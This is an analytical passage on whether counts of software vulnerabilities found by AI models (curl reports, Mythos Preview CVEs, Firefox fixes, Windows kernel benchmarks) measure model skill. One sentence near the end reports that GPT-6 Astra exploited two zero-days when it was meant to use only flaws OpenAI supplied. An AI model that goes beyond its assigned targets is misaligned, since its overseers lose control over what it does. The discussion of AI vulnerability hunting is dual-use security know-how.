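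Other cases suggest that money isn't essential. A member of the audience at Stenberg's talk said that reports to their project had risen by 600% even though it had never offered a bounty. Little CMS's maintainer thinks that his reporters want credit on GitHub. Bugcrowd found that some security companies seemed to be sending it poor reports from multiple fake accounts to train their own AI systems on its verdicts. Smaller rewards wouldn't stop them, because rejections are useful training data too.

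Failure to check seems to be the most general of these causes, because some people send unchecked reports whether or not there is a bounty. Better models reduce the damage by making more of the unchecked reports correct, but they don't give senders any more reason to check.

### Real flaws and maintainers who use AI

People who dislike AI often advise Stenberg to ignore the slop. He answers that the reports are now usually accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because AI found it would leave users exposed. For example, an Anthropic employee found the high-severity flaw from September with the company's OSS Scanner. It was one of 22 vulnerabilities that curl prepared to fix in its October release.

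Stenberg also uses these tools. By February they had found more than 100 bugs in curl that compilers, conventional scanners, fuzzing and human audits had missed. He has only praise for AISLE, whose staff have worked with the project for about a year. Their AI-assisted audit has led to 35 published vulnerabilities, more than any other group or person has found in curl. They have also written several dozen of the project's code changes, doing some of the work that an anonymous reporter leaves to the maintainers.

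The kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman also runs his own AI system to look for bugs, then writes the fix, takes responsibility for it and submits it in public, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*.

These benefits are real but smaller than one would expect from the totals. Nearly all the vulnerabilities that curl confirmed in recent years were of low or medium severity. Stenberg complains that many recent reports depend on strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use, so fixing them protects no one. Many reports turn out to describe bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. These reports help improve the program, but they could have gone to the ordinary bug tracker without taking the security team's time.

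The load may also be temporary. In *Significant raise of reports*, a March discussion, rgmoore (2026) quoted Tarreau's suspicion that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers were writing new ones. If so, the reports are clearing a backlog and should eventually decline. In October, Stenberg expected no relief for at least several months.

### Why these rates are poor measures of the models

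curl's confirmed share tripled between 2025 and April 2026, but that doesn't mean that AI models became three times as precise. The team usually doesn't know which model a reporter used. When curl added its question about AI, people answered honestly for three or four reports and then stopped admitting to it. By autumn every report involved AI to some extent, so there were no unaided reports left to compare with.

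Wordfence asks its reporters whether they used AI, and the share who said yes rose from 16% in late November 2025 to about 66% in the spring. Wordfence argues that they have no reason to lie because the reward is the same either way. That may be true, but reporters who used "some form of AI" may have used it to find the flaw or only to polish their English, and their answers don't identify the model.

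The share of reports a project confirms also depends on which ones users choose to send. Suppose a model produces 100 candidates, of which 10 are real. If a careless user sends all 100, the project confirms 10%. If a careful user tests them first and discards 80 of the 90 false ones, the project confirms 50% of the 20 it receives. The model's precision is 10% in both cases. Part of curl's recovery could therefore have come from careless users leaving when curl stopped paying for reports, or from tools that test their own findings before a person sees them.

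The standard for confirming a report also changes, as it did when curl raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities. Duplicates can lower the confirmation rate if a project doesn't count a second report of a real flaw as another confirmed vulnerability. If two people using an excellent model correctly reported the same flaw, such a project would confirm only one of the two reports.

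## What a count of new flaws says about the model

Suppose a company's new model finds 300 flaws in a program where its old model found 100, and all of them are real and new. The new model may be three times as good at finding flaws, or the company may have run it three times as often, given it better tools or more detailed instructions, or had engineers tell it where to look. The new model may also have searched parts of the program that nobody had examined before. The counts can be used to compare the models only if these conditions were similar, or if somebody can estimate how much the differences affected the counts.

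### The rise in CVEs after Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. In its June review of the model, Epoch AI counted high- and critical-severity CVEs from 21 notable organizations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected the count to keep rising because CVE records appear some time after discovery.

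The timing suggests a large gain in the ability to find flaws, and the organizations' accounts support this. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered the model as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's penetration testing (simulated attacks) in under three weeks. Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Mythos Preview had also found old flaws that earlier tools had missed during years of heavy testing.

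These accounts are weaker evidence than they seem. Palo Alto Networks was describing OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. A team that finds ten times as many bugs a week may simply be running far more searches, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the partners' spending stayed the same.

Spending on AI searches for software flaws has probably increased. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and OpenAI's Daybreak program added to the total. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much running them. Testing this would require knowing how much of the credit the partners used and how much they spent on similar searches in 2025.

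In a later experiment, *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had AI agents search 12 components of the Windows kernel. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had found 51 bugs after using a third of its budget and 116 after using all of it, an increase of 127%. A larger budget could therefore produce a rise nearly as large as April's without any change of model. It doesn't always, though, since xAI's Grok 4.7 went only from 18 bugs to 25.

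CVEs also vary in how many bugs they cover. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company groups the bugs it finds itself, so three CVEs in Firefox 150 cover 316 bugs. Another organization might have given each bug its own CVE. The graph could understate or overstate the rise in flaws, depending on how the 21 organizations assign CVEs.

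Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget. It thought the model's advantage more likely lay in fewer false positives and better judgment of which flaws to fix first. One reason is that the model is good at writing exploits, which lets it check whether a suspected flaw is real. Fewer false positives would save people time even if the model found no more real flaws. This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence about false positives is also limited. It comes largely from the impressions of curl's maintainers and Cloudflare, neither of whom compared the model with an earlier one under the same conditions.

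### Firefox before and after Mythos Preview

Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times the 22 it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. About two-thirds were of high severity both times, so a larger share of less serious flaws doesn't explain the increase.

The two searches differed in almost everything else.

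| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| **Who ran the search** | Anthropic's researchers | Mozilla's engineers |
| **Method** | Anthropic's own setup, with tools to check the results | Mozilla's pipeline, built on its fuzzing system and run on many machines at once |
| **Code searched** | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, beginning with the JavaScript engine | Files across the browser, one per job |
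| **Time** | Two weeks | No published figure |
| **Vulnerabilities** | 22, from 112 reports | 271 |
| **High severity** | 14 | 180 |

Mozilla built its pipeline after fixing the bugs that Anthropic sent in February. Its engineers first ran it with Opus 4.6, watched the model work and adjusted the instructions, and later switched to Mythos Preview. They credit the improvement to both better models and better techniques for using them.

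The most useful comparison would be the number of flaws that Opus 4.6 found in Mozilla's pipeline, but Mozilla describes it only as "an impressive amount." Mozilla's figures for April give some indication. It fixed 423 security bugs across all its releases that month. Mythos Preview found about 308 of them, including 271 in Firefox 150, and other models in the same pipeline found about 37. The ratio is about eight to one, but Mozilla doesn't say how often it ran each model, and it presumably used Mythos Preview for most of the work.

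Some of the differences between the searches put Mythos Preview at a disadvantage. Opus 4.6 searched first, so developers had already fixed the flaws it found, which were probably among the easier ones to find. Mozilla also had an "early version" of Mythos Preview, according to Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley (quoted in Willison, 2026). Epoch AI found that an early checkpoint of the model scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on exploit benchmarks, while the April release scored much higher. If Mozilla used that checkpoint, the released model might have found more flaws.

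The tenfold rise fairly describes what changed at Mozilla between February and April, when more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. The model, the pipeline and the people together produced that rise, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed.

### Recognizing a flaw and finding it

If older or cheaper models can find the same flaws, spending becomes a more plausible explanation for the rise. Soon after the Glasswing announcement, AISLE tested small models on some of Anthropic's best-known examples. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, reports that all eight models recognized the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. AISLE has an interest in this result because it sells a system that doesn't depend on any one model.

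Fort gave the models the one function that contained the flaw instead of having them search FreeBSD for it. Fort also told them that the function handled data from the network and which part of that data the sender controlled, and asked them to look for vulnerabilities. Each model answered in a single response, without tools. On a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, only one of the eight models worked out the whole problem, even though prompts in these tests often included hints about what to consider.

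After Fort published the results, a reader named Chase Brower gave one of the models the repaired FreeBSD function, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran seven of the models on both versions, usually three times each. They reported the flaw in all 20 runs on the faulty function, but correctly called the repaired one safe in only 6 of 19. GPT-OSS-120b was the only model that was right every time. A model that called everything vulnerable would also have passed the original test, so the eight-out-of-eight result is weak evidence of skill.

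Whoever chooses the excerpt has already done most of the search. The FreeBSD kernel has about 35,000 source files, and a model that starts from the whole kernel has to find the files that matter and trace how data reaches them, while leaving nearly all the others unflagged. Wrongly flagging 1% of the files would produce 350 false reports, which could easily hide a single real flaw. Fort acknowledges that the models' results are an upper bound on how well they would do in a fully autonomous search.

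AISLE then ran a fairer test. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that passes every file in a program to a cheap model, which writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws and reviews its own findings several times. Using GPT-5.4 nano, the scanner went through the whole FreeBSD kernel in ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the model's review. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores, and a number of them were real. FreeBSD's maintainer confirmed at least one bug, and AISLE reported another that had apparently been in the code for 26 years. AISLE spent less than $100 on model calls for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all the related tests.

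This is good evidence that a cheap model can find new bugs without a chosen excerpt. It is less clear whether it would have found the FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview found. When the scanner processed the file containing that flaw, six models detected it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in only 1 of 18. Fort argues that scanning the whole kernel would give the same result, because the scanner treats each file separately. That is true of detection, but the finding would also have to rank among the top 30 or 40 out of hundreds for anyone to read it.

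In *System Over Model, Tested*, the security researcher clearbluejar ran the same scanner on about 50 files around the flaw, using two small open-weight models. Neither model's final list included the flaw. Google's Gemma 4 31B marked 30 findings as valid, but when the researcher read them all, only one was a real defect, and it was unrelated to the flaw. When the researcher repeated the scan on the file containing the flaw, Gemma caught it all 17 times, so the original miss was bad luck. The false reports were a more lasting problem, though an extra step in which the model checked whether an attacker could reach the faulty code cut the 30 findings to five.

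Cheap models can therefore find some of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous, which supports the view that spending explains part of the rise. But these searches also left people with many false reports to read, and Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview reduces that work.

AISLE also uses counts to compare itself with its rivals. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts the CVEs that credit each company and cites a University of California, Berkeley, scoreboard that ranks AISLE first in three of eight categories. Public credits are good evidence that maintainers accepted the flaws, but like Anthropic's totals, they don't show how much anyone spent or how hard the software was to search.

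### Well-searched and neglected software

Mythos Preview found only one vulnerability in curl, which several AI tools had already searched. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good, since they seemed to have found everything in curl that Mythos Preview could.

But many flaws remained in curl. In June, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that AISLE had found six of 18 newly disclosed curl vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers confirmed more in the following months. People may have reported some of these before the Mythos Preview search in May, but the search evidently missed others. This doesn't show that Mythos Preview is weaker than the tools that found them, because its result came from one search of unknown effort, while AISLE's staff had been working with the project for months.

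Any competent model will find many flaws in a program that nobody has searched carefully, because the easy ones are still there, and its total will depend largely on how long it runs. When others have already searched the program thoroughly, the total shows what the model can add to their work. But the numbers are then so small that luck matters a great deal, and the difference between one flaw and none could disappear on a second try.

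*Revelio* (2026) describes a system that found 19 zero-days in production software for about $300. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) reports that tests on browser engines, which are among the most heavily audited software, found two new flaws in Chrome's engine and a duplicate in Firefox's. One of the Chrome flaws earned a $20,000 bounty. These counts don't establish that the system in *Revelio* is better at finding flaws, because the targets were so different.

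The order of searches matters for the same reason. The first model to search a program finds its easy flaws, so a better model that searches it later may find fewer new ones.

### Comparisons at equal budget

Since Epoch AI's review, researchers have published comparisons that control some of these conditions. The Windows study by Kim and colleagues, from November 2026, comes closest to an equal-budget test. Every model could write up to three million tokens for each of the 12 components, with the same analysis tools and no internet access. A bug counted only if the agent's proof of concept crashed a fresh copy of Windows and a judging model accepted the explanation. The researchers also checked which crashes still worked on a version of Windows nine months newer, and they call those bugs zero-days.

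| Model | Bugs found | Still present nine months later | Cost of the search | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 116 | 46 | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56 | 23 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | 25 | 11 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 13 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 11 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | 13 | 5 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4 | 1 | $92 | $23 |

GPT-6 Sol's lead is too large to be explained by the choice of budget. It found twice as many bugs as Opus 5 for less than half the money. However, the same number of tokens costs more on some models than on others, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent by far the least per bug. A larger budget wouldn't necessarily let it catch up, since it found only two bugs in the last third of its run, while Sol found 43.

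The smaller differences are less reliable. Most models searched each component only once. Kim and colleagues repeated the search only with Sol, whose highest and lowest totals differed by as much as 21% of the average. Sol also judged the reports, which could have favored its own, but human reviewers rejected only one of the 277 reports it accepted in this comparison. A grant from OpenAI supported the work.

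The count in this study also depended heavily on the tools and targets. With two-thirds of the budget, Sol averaged 70 bugs when it had a disassembler, which turns a program's machine code into a more readable form. Without one it found 23, about as many as Grok found with one. Three-quarters of the bugs were in three components that read disk images. Sol found 99 there and Opus 5 found 39, but each found 17 in the other nine components.

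In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), two researchers at the investment firm Georgian, got a very different ranking. They ran 24 combinations of model and agent software through the same pipeline on about 150 files from a web program in commercial use, whose flaws weren't public at the time. Every combination searched the same code, but the budget wasn't fixed. GLM-5.3 averaged 121 confirmed security flaws per run and Opus 5 averaged 76.5, whereas on Windows, Opus 5 had found more than four times as many bugs as GLM-5.3.

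The tasks probably explain much of this reversal. The web program came as readable source code, and agents could report a flaw without demonstrating it. On Windows, they had to work from machine code and produce a crash. GLM 5.3 caused 76 crashes there in about 12,600 experiments, while Sol caused 431 in about 13,300. The standards also differed. Galea Curmi and Wilde confirmed flaws through reviews by other models and proof-of-concept tests, not through the program's maintainers. They counted 265 distinct flaws in those 150 files, but a strict project might call many of them ordinary bugs or accepted risks.

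Galea Curmi and Wilde also varied the instructions. With a minimal prompt, GPT-5.5 found 80 flaws per run and GLM-5.1 found 30.5, a ratio of 2.6. With a detailed prompt that listed types of vulnerability and common mistakes, the totals were 86.5 and 71.5, a ratio of 1.2. GLM-5.1's runs also cost about five times as much with the detailed prompt, so part of its gain may have come from working longer. A reader who saw the totals for only one prompt could conclude that the models were far apart or nearly equal, depending on the prompt.

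The count also depends on how many times the model is run. An average run found 68% to 91% of the flaws that the same model found in two runs, depending on the model. Even in two runs, no model found more than about 60% of the 265 flaws, so a team that used several models would have found more than a team that used only the best one.

Other recent comparisons use the same targets for each model but mix discovery with exploitation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real systems with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of those rated hard, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the highest category. Some challenges require the model to find a new flaw, but it can solve others by exploiting a known one. OpenAI also found that Astra exploited recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far fewer tokens.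 Astra used two zero-days in that test, although it was meant to exploit flaws that OpenAI had supplied.

None of these studies includes a Mythos model. The nearest substitute is Anthropic's private OSS-Fuzz test, which runs every model on roughly the same repositories. Mythos Preview's crash rate was about 15 percentage points above Opus 4.8's, a much smaller difference than the tenfold one for Firefox. Both results could be right, because if the test counts only the worst crash in each repository, a model that finds ten flaws in a program scores no higher than one that finds a single flaw of the same severity.
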